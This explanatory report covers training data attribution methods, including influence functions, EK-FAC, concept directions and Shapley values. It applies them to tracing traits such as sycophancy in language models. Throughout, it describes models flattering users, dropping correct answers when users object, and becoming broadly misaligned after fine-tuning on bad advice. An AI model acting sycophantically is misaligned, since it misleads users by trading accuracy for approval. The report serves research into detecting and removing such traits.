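# Tracing diffuse traits such as sycophancy to many correlated training examples

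## Traits, training data and what attribution means

Training data attribution is a family of methods for tracing a machine learning model's behavior back to the data it learned from. The models in this report are language models, which are neural networks that produce text piece by piece. Developers set a model's parameters, billions of internal numbers, by training it on example texts. Attribution methods estimate how the model's behavior would differ if some of those texts had been missing or had counted for more. These estimates are much more useful for some behaviors than for others.

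Researchers can trace some model behaviors to a single training document. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about two million news articles, and compared the models trained on a given article with those that were not. One article was a Reuters report on archaeologists in a cliffside cave in Israel. Models trained on it correctly predicted about 38 percentage points more of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a second copy of the report than the other models did. For most other texts in the test, no single article mattered, presumably because the models were drawing on patterns common to many articles.

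A trait is a general tendency that a model shows across many prompts, and researchers measure it with a score averaged over a test set. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with, flatter or affirm the user, even when this makes the model's answers less accurate. When a model has this trait, thousands of training examples with agreeable, encouraging or deferential answers are possible causes. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied one form of sycophancy, the habit of dropping a correct answer when the user objects to it. In the open model Olmo 3, this habit grows sharply during one stage of training, yet the roughly 260,000 examples in that stage contain no overt instance of it.

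### The stages of training

Developers build a language model in stages, each with its own data. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers released the data and intermediate models from every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes these stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, up to 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3. Mid-training continues on a smaller, more specialized mix of 100 billion tokens, rich in mathematics, code and question answering. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers to prompts. In preference training, people or another model choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training moves the model towards the preferred answer. Olmo 3 used direct preference optimization (DPO) for this stage. In reinforcement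 learning, the model writes its own answers, and training strengthens those that earn a high reward, such as mathematical answers that an automatic check finds correct.

The boundaries between training stages are not well defined. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term mid-training has no standard definition, and uses it for any phase between pre-training and the later stages. Ettinger and colleagues include instructions and worked reasoning in mid-training to prepare the model for later stages, so a model may already behave somewhat like a chat assistant before SFT begins.

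An attribution result usually holds for one training stage, with the others fixed. If deleting SFT examples does not change sycophancy, the cause may lie in mid-training or earlier data. What counts as an example also differs by stage: a stretch of text in pre-training, a prompt with its answer in SFT, and a prompt with two competing answers in preference training.

### Attribution as a counterfactual question

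Attribution aims to identify the training examples that cause a behavior, which may not be the ones that resemble it. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) frames this as the question of how adding a copy of a given example to the dataset would change the trained parameters and, in turn, the model's outputs. The same question applies to removing an example.

Write θ(D) for the parameters that come out of training on a dataset D, and φ for the trait score of the resulting model. The leave-one-out effect of an example z is the change in the score when developers remove z and retrain:

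LOO(z) = φ(θ(D without z)) − φ(θ(D))

Suppose the sycophancy score is 32.00 with z in the training data and 31.99 without it. The leave-one-out effect of z is then −0.01, meaning z raised the score by 0.01.

The definition is simple, but applying it is too expensive for almost everyone. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, point out that measuring the effect of each of n examples takes n + 1 trainings. Ettinger and colleagues put a single run of their 32-billion-parameter model, from pre-training to the finished version, at about 56 days on 1,024 processors, or $2.75 million. Retraining only the SFT stage costs far less, but two trainings on identical data still give slightly different models because the starting values and the order of the examples are random. This variation can hide the effect of one example. Averaging over many trainings helps,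 but ten times the precision takes about a hundred times as many models.

The group effect is the same comparison for a whole set of examples, S:

Group(S) = φ(θ(D without S)) − φ(θ(D))

*GUDA* (2026), a paper on image generators, defines influence in this way for groups such as an artistic style, by comparing the full model with one trained without the group. For sycophancy, S might be every answer that opens by praising the user's question. A group effect need not equal the sum of its members' leave-one-out effects. Measuring it also requires someone to choose the group, because there are too many possible groups to test them all. There are more than 10²³ ways to pick ten examples out of a thousand.

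### The influence function

An influence function estimates the effect of an example without any retraining. Statisticians devised the idea in the 1970s to study how sensitive their estimates were to individual data points. For a trait score φ and a training example z the formula is:

I(z) = −∇φ(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ is the list of the model's parameters after training. L(z, θ) is the loss, which is high when the model predicts the example z badly. The gradient ∇L(z, θ) lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases, so training on z pushes the model in the direction of the negative gradient. The gradient ∇φ(θ) lists how fast the trait score rises as each parameter increases. The raised T means multiplying two such lists entry by entry and adding up the products.

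The Hessian, H, describes the curvature of the average loss over the training data. In directions where the loss curves steeply, one example cannot shift the parameters far, because even a small move makes the model much worse on the rest of the data. The same example shifts them further in directions where the loss is nearly flat. Multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, accounts for this difference.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) explain where the formula comes from in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. Giving z a small extra weight ε in the training loss shifts the best parameters slightly. The rate of that shift at ε = 0 is −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ), and multiplying it by ∇φ(θ) gives the rate of change in the trait score. In a dataset of N examples, each has weight 1/N, so adding a second copy of z changes the score by about I(z)/N. Removing z changes it by about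 −I(z)/N, which estimates the leave-one-out effect.

Suppose a model has a single parameter, the loss gradient on z is −2, the gradient of the trait score is 3 and the curvature is 4. Then I(z) = −3 × ¼ × (−2) = 1.5, and removing z from a dataset of 1,000 examples should lower the score by 0.0015. If the curvature were 40, the predicted drop would be ten times smaller.

The formula leaves the choice of φ open. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) allows any behavior that can be written as a smooth function of the parameters, such as the loss summed over a test set. It gives sycophancy as an example of a behavior that one test answer may not capture, because sycophantic answers vary so much. The choice of φ also determines what the sign of I(z) means. A training example that increases sycophancy gets a positive I(z) if φ is a sycophancy score, but a negative one if φ is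 the loss on a set of sycophantic answers, because making those answers more likely lowers the loss.

#### What EK-FAC does

H is too large to store, let alone invert. It has one row and one column for every parameter, so for a model with 7 billion parameters it would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. The usual remedy is an approximation called eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC), which Grosse and colleagues applied to language models of up to 52 billion parameters.

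The first step is to replace H with a close relative, the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which never has negative curvature, and to add a small constant ("damping") so that an inverse always exists. EK-FAC then treats each layer separately, ignoring interactions between layers. The gradient of a layer's weights is a product of the signals entering the layer and the error signals coming back from its output. EK-FAC treats these two as statistically independent, which lets it build the layer's curvature from two small tables. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full curvature table would have about a trillion entries, while the two small ones have about a million each. Finally, the eigenvalue correction keeps the main directions of curvature that the two tables imply, but re-measures how much the gradients vary along each direction.

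With the approximation, a researcher computes the trait's half of the formula, ∇φ(θ)ᵀH⁻¹, once and combines it with the gradient of each training example. This makes it feasible to score a large dataset, although calculating all those gradients still takes a lot of compute.

The derivation of influence scores assumes that training has reached a single best set of parameters. Large networks have many equally good solutions, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. For such networks, the formula approximates how the model would respond to extra weight on z while staying close to its present parameters and outputs. Grosse and colleagues tested their scores against this local response and left open how well it reflects full training. A high influence score is therefore a prediction about retraining that only retraining can confirm.

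### The assumption that few examples are responsible

The formula gives every training example a score and does not assume that only a few are responsible for a behavior. People add that assumption when they treat the fifty highest-ranked examples as an explanation, or delete the top few percent and expect the behavior to disappear.

In *LMD3*, Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues (2024) call this assumption the "data attribution hypothesis", the belief that specific behaviors of a model trace back to a specific set of training examples. The critical part, usually unstated, is that the set is small relative to the corpus. Their method does not assume a small set. It estimates how densely the training data covers the region of text around a given test question, so many loosely similar examples can all contribute to the result.

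The small-set assumption holds for the Reuters report but may fail badly for a trait such as sycophancy. Suppose 20,000 examples contribute equally to a sycophancy score and together add 20 points. Each has a leave-one-out effect of −0.001 points, so deleting the hundred highest-ranked examples lowers the score by only 0.1 points, too little to notice. The deletion would look like a failure even if the ranking were perfect. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* draws a similar practical distinction, that attribution works well for behaviors that depend on a few data points and poorly for those that any large enough subset of the data would produce.

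### Concentrated, diffuse, redundant and elicited

A trait is concentrated if it mostly disappears when developers remove a small share of the training data. Planted errors are the clearest example. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, includes training data with false facts, such as the claim that the Italian cheese caciocavallo comes from Canada. Removing the ten highest-ranked examples for each such subject and retraining the model made it repeat the falsehoods less often. Sycophancy would be concentrated if it came from, for example, a few hundred fawning customer-service scripts.

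A trait is diffuse if its cause is spread across so much of the data that removing any small part changes the trait little. Blank and colleagues concluded that sycophancy is diffuse in the Olmo 3 preference data after filtering out up to 60,000 examples had little effect on it. A poor ranking of the examples could produce the same result, but they note that the same filtering method works on other behaviors. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) similarly reports that, for the same model, removing 30,000 pairs reduced sycophancy only slightly compared with baselines.

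Training examples are redundant if they can replace one another, so removing some has little effect while others remain. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, trained models on question-and-answer records, some of which had near-copies in the data. A record with near-copies had about a third of the usual effect on the model's prediction of that same record, although the models reproduced its text far more closely. Redundancy is different from many small effects adding up. If 20,000 examples each add a small amount to a trait, removing half of them halves the trait, but if any 2,000 of them can produce the full trait, removing half has no effect. In the second case, 2,000 examples are sufficient and no single example is necessary. Hammoudeh and Lowd observe that most influence methods search for necessary examples.

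Finally, a trait is elicited if the model already had the capacity for it and a later stage of training brings it out without teaching it. Google DeepMind's hypotheses about its Gemini model include a possible example. Gemini may learn an assistant persona, among many others, during pre-training. SFT examples that identify the model as Gemini would then bring out that persona, along with habits that appear nowhere in the SFT data. If sycophancy arose this way, searching the SFT data for flattering answers could miss the examples responsible, because they need not contain any flattery.

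## Turning a trait into something that can be attributed

The influence formula needs a target φ, a number that changes smoothly with the model's parameters, and sycophancy scores rarely have that form. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel et al., 2026) measured sycophancy in the usual way, by sampling answers from a model, having a second model judge each one, and taking the share judged sycophantic. Because that share is calculated from yes-or-no judgments of sampled text, it has no gradient to put into the formula.

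Researchers therefore use a smoother stand-in, such as the loss on one sycophantic answer, an average over many answers, or the activation of a concept direction (a vector in the model's internal activations that represents the trait). The influence scores then identify training examples that affect the stand-in, including those that affect parts of it unrelated to sycophancy.

### The loss on one answer

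Suppose a user shares a poem about a dog and the model calls it a masterpiece. The loss on this answer is a sum over its tokens, so its gradient is too. Most of the tokens concern dogs, poetry, grammar and the layout of a reply, and only a few express the flattery. A training example scores highly if it makes any of these tokens more likely, so a candid review of another dog poem could outrank a flattering reply about a business plan.

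Kowal and colleagues give an example of this from a model they fine-tuned partly on extreme opinions. The test answer encouraged violent revenge but also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech laws. They grouped the training examples with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into recognizable features. The groups with the most influence on the answer's loss concerned legal terms, tax relief and food. When they instead used a concept direction for "evil" as the target, the most influential groups concerned slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

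That is one answer, chosen as an illustration. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a more systematic test in *Under the Influence*. They trained small models with and without the sentences that carry a given fact or grammatical pattern, and checked whether influence scores picked out those sentences. For facts such as Paris being the capital of France, only 19% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both entities (here, Paris and France), and another 66% mentioned just one.

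A contrast can remove some of the irrelevant matches. Sindlinger and colleagues scored each training sentence z by its influence on a correct test sentence minus its influence on an incorrect version:

ΔI(z) = I(z, correct) − I(z, incorrect)

Whatever the two versions share cancels out. For sycophancy, the pair would be a flattering and a candid reply to the same poem. For two of the four grammatical patterns that Sindlinger and colleagues tested, the correct sentence alone did not retrieve the right examples, so the contrast was essential. Even with the contrast, the method was far from reliable. For reflexive pronouns such as "himself", at most 30% of the top ten sentences contained the pattern, while a simple keyword search scored 100%. The models were tiny by current standards, and Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier evidence that influence scores reflect more abstract similarities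 in larger models.

### An average over many answers

Averaging the target over many sycophantic answers dilutes features specific to any one answer, such as being about dogs or tax, and keeps the flattery they share. A plain average also keeps everything else they have in common, such as being in English and offering advice.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, found a way to remove these shared features too. They studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on narrow bad advice makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They sampled ten answers to each of 44 questions and had a judge model grade every answer. They then subtracted the average grade for the question and used the result to weight each answer's gradient. Written for a trait such as sycophancy, where a higher grade means more of the trait, the target's gradient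 is:

∇φ ≈ Σ (sᵢ − s̄) ∇log p(yᵢ | x)

Here sᵢ is the grade of answer yᵢ to question x, s̄ is the average grade for that question, and p is the probability the model assigns to the answer. If three answers get grades of 8, 6 and 1, the average is 5 and the weights are +3, +1 and −4. The weights add up to zero, so a feature that contributes equally to all three answers cancels out. The weighted sum also approximates the gradient of the expected grade, which brings the target close to the score that developers report.

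Paulo and colleagues built the target from only half of the questions and got the same behavior in their retraining experiments, which suggests that the behavior does not depend on the questions' exact wording. The method needs answers to the same question to get different grades. If a model flatters the user in all ten answers and they all get the same grade, every weight is zero and the question contributes nothing.

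### The activation of a concept direction

As a language model reads text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token. These are its activations. The simplest way to find a concept direction is to collect activations from examples with and without the trait, average each group, and subtract:

v = mean(activations with the trait) − mean(activations without it)

The examples without the trait need as much care as those with it. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, used exchanges in which a user claiming to be a geography professor says Bishkek is in Germany. The sycophantic reply agrees, and the candid one says it is in Kyrgyzstan. If every candid reply disagreed with the user, the direction could represent agreement rather than sycophancy. To prevent this, they included cases where the user is right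 and the model honestly agrees, as 29% of the candid examples.

A direction can be used to detect a trait or to steer it, which means adding the direction to the activations to see whether the behavior changes. Earlier work suggested that directions from logistic regression, a standard classifier, are best for detection and that differences of means are best for steering. Bajwa and Poesio confirmed this pattern for deception and for awareness of high stakes, but found the reverse for sycophancy, partly because of the data. A direction that detects sycophancy well may therefore not be the best one for controlling it.

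The choice of test items matters less if they share a format. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which uses a sycophancy direction to score whole training sets, extracted a second direction from entirely different items of the same type. The cosine similarity between the two was between 0.89 and 0.96, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. This does not show that either direction covers other kinds of sycophancy.

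### Concept Influence and its shortcuts

Concept Influence, the method of Kowal and colleagues, puts a concept direction into the influence formula. The target is the activation a of a test answer at one layer, projected onto the direction v:

f(θ) = vᵀa(test answer; θ)

The score of a training example z is then:

I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Kowal and colleagues leave out the minus sign, which reverses the meaning of a positive score. The method still needs test answers, so they take the fine-tuned model's own answers that a judge rated highest for the trait and average their gradients.

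Three simplifications make this formula require much less computation. The first replaces H⁻¹ with the identity matrix, which ignores curvature and leaves the product of the two gradients.

The second uses the chain rule to split each gradient into two parts: how the parameters change the activations, written J, and how the activations change the target or the loss. For the target, the second part is just v. For the training example, call it g. The score becomes:

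−vᵀ J(test) J(train)ᵀ g

The product of the two J terms describes how far a change learned on the training example carries over to the test answer. Replacing it with the identity leaves −vᵀg, which no longer depends on the test answer.

In the third step, −g is the direction in which the activations would have to move to make the training answer more likely. Kowal and colleagues treat it as proportional to the gap between the activations on the training answer y and those on the answer y′ that the model would have given to the same prompt x:

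Projection difference = vᵀ[a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

This is a plausible substitution more than a proof, because a gradient and a gap between two activations can point in different directions. Leaving out the model's own answer gives the plain dot product, which they call the vector filter:

Vector filter = vᵀa(x, y)

The two shortcuts can rank examples differently. Suppose one training answer has a sycophancy projection of 5, and the model's own answer to the same prompt has 4.5. A second training answer has a projection of 3, and the model's own answer to that prompt has 1. The vector filter ranks the first example higher, 5 to 3. Projection difference ranks the second higher, 2 to 0.5, because training on it should change the model more.

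Kowal and colleagues timed the methods on 1,000 training examples:

| Method | What it needs for each training example | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Influence | A gradient | 1,170 |
| Influence function | A gradient | 1,161 |
| Projection difference | Activations, plus a newly generated answer | 142 |
| Vector filter | Activations | 57 |

The times for the two gradient methods exclude the calculation of the inverse Hessian, so the real gap is larger.

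### Testing the methods by retraining

Kowal and colleagues tested all four methods on two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, and two traits, "evil" and sycophancy. They fine-tuned the models on four datasets: extreme opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice and wrong solutions to school math problems. Half of each dataset was benign and half was bad. A judge model scored how strongly each fine-tuned model showed the trait, from 0 to 100. They then ranked the training examples with each method, removed the highest- or lowest-ranked ones, retrained the model and scored it again.

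Removing the highest-ranked examples generally lowered the trait score substantially. Concept Influence did better than the ordinary influence function across the datasets and traits. For sycophancy in Qwen, both Concept Influence and projection difference beat the influence function on every dataset, and projection difference was best on opinions and medical advice. Kowal and colleagues suggest this is because Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic, at about 5%, so subtracting what the model would have said anyway helped. The vector filter worked well for sycophancy in Llama on the same two datasets.

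The comparison does not show whether a concept direction is better than a good average. The influence function in these tests used the loss on a few answers that all scored highly for the trait, with no low-scoring answers for contrast. A target like that of Paulo and colleagues might have narrowed the gap.

#### More of the trait from less data

Training on only the top 10 to 20% of the data could produce a model with a much higher evil score than training on all of it. For the insecure code dataset, Kowal and colleagues report a score of about 1% after training on the full dataset and about 10% after training on the selected part.

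This result shows that the selected examples are sufficient to produce the trait. It doesn't show that the trait is concentrated in them, because the remaining bad examples may be redundant with them. Half of the full dataset was also benign and may have weakened the trait, whereas a good selection consists mostly of bad examples. Finding bad examples that were planted as half of a dataset is also easier than finding sycophancy in ordinary data, where no one has labeled the examples.

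#### Where projection fails

The shortcuts did worst when the training data's subject matter was far from the trait. On the mathematics dataset, the vector filter sometimes failed completely to identify the harmful examples, and projection difference was less reliable than the gradient methods. In one problem, Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May. The bad solution doubles 48 instead of halving it and gets a total of 144 instead of 72. Nothing in this text reads as evil, so its activations may project only weakly onto an evil direction, even if training on many such errors makes a model worse in general. The discarded J terms are the part of the formula that could capture this indirect effect.

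When the training data was closer to the trait, the vector filter, which needed the least compute, could work best. Kowal and colleagues also fine-tuned a Qwen model on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by people. Training on all of it raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil score of 0.8.

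### Whether sycophancy is one trait

Each of these targets reduces sycophancy to a single number or direction. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) points out that a model can agree with a user without praising them, praise them without agreeing, or do both. If these behaviors have different causes in the training data, a single target mixes those causes.

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, looked for separate directions in a model's activations for three behaviors: agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user. They used only questions that the model answered correctly when no user had expressed an opinion. In the early layers of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99, but by layer 25 the cosine had fallen to about 0.07. The praise direction's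 cosine with each of them stayed below 0.2 across the layers. Adding any one direction to the activations changed the matching behavior and left the other two nearly unchanged. The result held in smaller models from two families.

*Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, July 2026) divides sycophancy into three modes by apparent motive: agreeing out of warmth, to win approval, or to avoid conflict. The researchers wrote a character description for each mode, plus a neutral one, and gave the model Gemma-2-9B the same 948 situations under every description. Each situation put pressure on the model to agree, for example a manager asking it to approve misleading figures.

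The answers were hard to tell apart by their text. A judge model given only the text identified the right character 57.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among the five options, which included the neutral character and a deliberately blunt one. The judge recognized the blunt character 92.2% of the time, but the conflict-avoiding one only 18.7% of the time. From layer 14 onward, a simple linear classifier sorted the model's activations by character with 100% accuracy.

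The contrast is less striking than it looks, because the classifier and the judge had different information. The activations came from the end of the prompt, which contained the character description, so the classifier may have picked up traces of it. Jain and colleagues checked this with 80 new scenarios that had no character descriptions, and a newly trained classifier still separated the modes with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18. But each mode in this set came with its own type of situation, such as a vulnerable friend, a chance of promotion or a hostile colleague, and Jain and colleagues caution that the separation may reflect regularities in the situation text. A classifier trained on the original prompts reached at most 81.7% on the new ones, and only after a correction for the overall shift in activations.

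About 40% of the variation that separates the modes from the neutral character lies along directions the modes share, which would explain why a single sycophancy direction can still work.

Other evidence suggests that sycophancy generalizes across subjects. Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned five models on sycophantic answers to legal or medical questions. The models became about as sycophantic on finance, security and sports as on the training subject. However, the judge rated sycophancy as a whole, so the experiment does not show whether praise and false agreement spread together.

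### How a mixture can look diffuse

A composite score can make concentrated traits look diffuse. Suppose a sycophancy score is the average of ten narrower scores, for praise, false agreement, backing down under pressure and so on. Each narrower score is 30 points and comes entirely from its own 2,000 examples in a dataset of 100,000, so each trait is concentrated in 2% of the data. Removing the 2,000 examples behind praise lowers the praise score from 30 to 0, but lowers the composite score only from 30 to 27.

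Ranking the examples by their effect on the composite does not help, because all 20,000 contributing examples have the same effect, 0.0015 points each. The top 2,000 would therefore be a mixture of all ten kinds. Removing them would lower every component by about a tenth, and sycophancy would seem spread thinly over the data.

A composite score can hide the influence of a training example that pushes two components of a trait in opposite directions. A cautious answer that gives way to an angry user might teach a model to back down but also make it less effusive. If the two effects are equal in size, the example gets a composite score of zero even though it affects both components.

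Concept directions have a similar problem. If the components have perpendicular directions of equal length, a direction that mixes k of them equally has a cosine of 1/√k with each one, which is 0.58 for three components and 0.32 for ten. A training answer that contains only praise would then register about a third as strongly on the ten-part direction as on the praise direction, and unrelated variation could easily hide it. The loss is smaller when components overlap, as the three modes of Jain and colleagues do.

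The remedy is to attribute each component separately and measure it again after retraining. With projection scores, this takes little extra compute because the same activations can be reused for any number of directions. But researchers still have to think of the components first. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), which screens training texts along eight trait directions, notes that the method cannot flag a problem no one anticipated.

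Blank and colleagues found that sycophancy was diffuse in Olmo 3. They measured only one narrow form of it, backing down when the user objects, so a mixture of praise and agreement is unlikely to explain the result. That form could still be divided by motive, since a model might back down out of warmth in some answers and to avoid conflict in others.

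## Why near-duplicate examples mislead example-by-example scores

Even for a narrow, well-measured trait, scores for single examples can mislead when many examples teach the model the same thing. Suppose a fine-tuning dataset contains 1,000 answers that open with nearly the same line of praise. Suppose also that the model's sycophancy score depends only on m, the number of these near-copies in its training data:

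t(m) = m / (m + 50)

The score is 0 with no copies, 0.5 with 50, 0.667 with 100 and 0.952 with all 1,000. The first 100 copies account for 70% of the final score.

The curve is the exact solution to a small regression problem with made-up numbers. Each copy pulls a single parameter towards 1, and a penalty as strong as 50 copies pulls it towards 0.

### Removing one copy at a time

Removing one of the 1,000 copies lowers the score from 0.952381 to 0.952336, a drop of about 0.000045. Every copy has this same leave-one-out effect, so the effects add up to 0.045. Removing all the copies lowers the score by 0.952, about 21 times as much. Removing 900 of them still leaves a score of 0.667.

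Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, give an exact formula that explains the gap. It applies to linear regression with one coefficient, β. If S is the set of removed examples, then:

β − β(without S) = (sum of xᵢrᵢ over S) / (sum of xᵢ² over the remaining examples)

Here xᵢ is an example's input and rᵢ is its residual, the gap between its correct value and the model's prediction. The numerator measures how strongly the removed examples were pulling on the coefficient, and the denominator measures how strongly the remaining examples constrain it.

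In the regression version of the 1,000 copies, every input is 1, every residual is 0.0476, and the penalty adds 50 to the denominator. Removing one copy gives a change of 0.0476/1,049, or 0.000045. Removing all of them gives 47.6/50, or 0.952. The numerator grows a thousandfold, as it would if we summed the single-copy effects, but the denominator also falls from 1,049 to 50.

Scoring examples one at a time can push near-duplicate copies far down a ranking. Suppose the dataset also contains 400 unrelated examples that each add 0.0001 to the score, and all 400 rank above every copy. Deleting those 400 lowers the score by 0.04 but leaves the copies, which together account for 0.952.

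Konrad and Kuschnig call an example's influence "masked" when the example looks unimportant until others are removed. They show a dataset of five points in which the most influential set of three does not include the most influential single point. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) describes how masking can cause methods that add up single-example scores to wrongly indicate that no small subset of the data would overturn a conclusion.

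Konrad and Kuschnig's algorithm finds the most influential set without checking every possible one, but it works only for models that reduce to a regression with one coefficient of interest.

*Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu et al., 2024) examines a more general remedy, which is to remove the top example, rescore the rest and repeat. This would help with the copies, because each one matters more as the others are removed. With 100 copies left, removing one lowers the score by 0.0022, about 50 times the original effect. But getting down to 100 would take hundreds of rounds of scoring.

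### Shapley values under duplication

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides a joint result among the participants. When training examples are added one at a time, an example's Shapley value is how much adding it raises the score, averaged over all possible orders.

The 1,000 copies are interchangeable, so each has the same Shapley value, 0.00095. That is 21 times the leave-one-out effect, and the values add up to the correct total of 0.952. However, they do not predict the effect of removing only part of the group. The Shapley values of 900 copies add up to 0.857, but removing those copies lowers the score by only 0.286.

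*Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (Brajovic, Kreplin and Huber, 2026) uses a dataset of eight points to show how duplication affects each kind of score. The points form clusters of three, two, two and one. Each cluster adds a fixed amount, u, to the model's accuracy if at least one of its points is in the training data. Removing any single point from the three larger clusters therefore doesn't change accuracy, so each of those points has a leave-one-out score of zero. The point in a cluster by itself has a score of u.

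For the Shapley value, a point earns credit only if it arrives before the rest of its cluster. In a cluster of n points, the chance of this is 1/n, so the Shapley value is u/n. The Banzhaf value, which averages over all subsets of the data instead of all orders, shrinks much faster:

| Cluster size | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u | u | u |
| 2 | 0 | u/2 | u/2 |
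| 3 | 0 | u/3 | u/4 |
| n (2 or more) | 0 | u/n | u/2ⁿ⁻¹ |

A low value can thus mean that an example is unimportant, or that it is important but has many copies. Brajovic and colleagues show how this causes problems when developers prune a dataset by deleting the lowest-valued examples first. Developers who follow Shapley values delete all three points of the largest cluster before any others, and accuracy falls as soon as they delete the third. It is better to keep one point from each cluster for as long as possible.

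Shapley values also depend on the test set. If one cluster has three times as many training points and three times as many test points as another, its u is three times larger, and every training example has the same Shapley value. Suppose 90% of the flattering training examples are about creative writing and 10% are about medicine, and the test prompts have the same mix. If each subject behaves like one of these clusters, a medical example will have the same Shapley value as a creative-writing one.

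### Adding examples and removing them

Adding up single-example scores overestimates the effect of adding similar examples and underestimates the effect of removing them. The first copy of an example raises the sycophancy score by 0.0196. A developer who multiplies this by 1,000 would predict that 1,000 copies raise the score by 19.6, but the maximum score is 1 and the actual gain is 0.952.

The same happens on a smaller scale when the model has already trained on 1,000 copies. Adding up their leave-one-out effects predicts that another 1,000 would raise the score by 0.045, but the actual gain is 0.023. The same sum is about a twentieth of the true effect of removing the original 1,000.

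Hu and colleagues call the second error amplification. In linear regression, removing all c identical copies of an example has this many times the effect of removing one:

c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

Here h is the leverage of a single example, which measures how strongly that example determines the model's prediction for it. The ratio is always greater than c and grows without limit as h approaches 1/c. For the 1,000 copies, h is 1/1,050 and the ratio is about 20,980.

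Groups of different examples need not follow this pattern. Hu and colleagues also describe cancellation, in which removing two examples together has less effect than removing only one of them.

However, the understatement is common on real data. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) trained logistic regression models on five datasets and built 1,700 groups for each dataset, each with 0.25% to 25% of the training examples. They made most groups coherent, for example by clustering similar examples, and then retrained without each group. Summed influence usually underestimated the effect of removing a group, but it still ranked the groups in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.89 to 0.99, where 1 means an identical order.

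This is encouraging for developers who only want to know which of several groups has the largest effect. But Koh and colleagues also constructed cases where the predicted and actual effects had opposite signs, and they left open whether their results hold for neural networks.

### The interaction-aware influence function

The ordinary influence function makes two linear approximations. It assumes that the parameters move in proportion to the weight removed from the training examples, and that the trait score changes in proportion to that movement. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) keeps the first approximation and improves the second.

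Write uᵢ for H⁻¹∇L(zᵢ, θ), the direction in which removing example zᵢ moves the parameters. Removing a set S from a dataset of N examples then shifts them by about:

δ = (1/N) Σ uᵢ

The ordinary method multiplies this shift by the gradient of the trait score. Heo and colleagues add the next term of the Taylor expansion:

φ(θ + δ) − φ(θ) ≈ ∇φ(θ)ᵀδ + ½ δᵀH_φ δ

H_φ is the curvature of the trait score, as opposed to H, the curvature of the training loss. Substituting the formula for δ gives the interaction-aware estimate of the group effect:

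Group(S) ≈ −(1/N) Σᵢ I(zᵢ) + (1/2N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢᵀH_φ uⱼ

The first term is the usual sum of influence scores. The second has an entry for every pair of examples in the set, including each example paired with itself. If the set consists of n near-copies, the uᵢ are nearly the same, so the first term grows in proportion to n and the second in proportion to n².

Adding the examples instead of removing them reverses the sign of δ. This changes the sign of the first term but not of the second, pairwise term, which contains δ twice. A trait score near its ceiling curves downwards, which makes the entries for similar pairs negative. The pairwise term then increases the predicted drop from removing near-copies and reduces the predicted gain from adding them, correcting both errors.

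If φ is a loss, it usually curves upwards, so the entries for similar pairs are positive. Heo and colleagues prove that for logistic regression the sign also depends on the labels. Two similar inputs are redundant if they have the same label, but if their labels differ, they help the classifier more together than their separate scores indicate.

#### Tests on groups and on instruction data

Heo and colleagues tested the formula on six combinations of dataset and model. They used logistic regression on handwritten digits, a small neural network on handwritten digits, clothing images and two regression datasets, and a larger network, ResNet-9, on photographs. For each combination, they formed 50 groups, each made up of a random training example and the 399 others for which the model's predictions were most similar, or 100 examples in total for one small regression dataset. They then retrained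 the model without each group and compared the formula's ranking of the effects with the actual ranking.

The interaction-aware estimate had the highest rank correlation in all six cases, up to 0.67 above summed influence. On the harder combinations, summed influence had a correlation near zero, far below what Koh and colleagues found. One reason may be that their groups varied a hundredfold in size, which makes them easier to rank, while these were all the same size within each test. Their models were also all linear. The test measured only the order of the groups, so it does not show whether the predicted effects were the right size.

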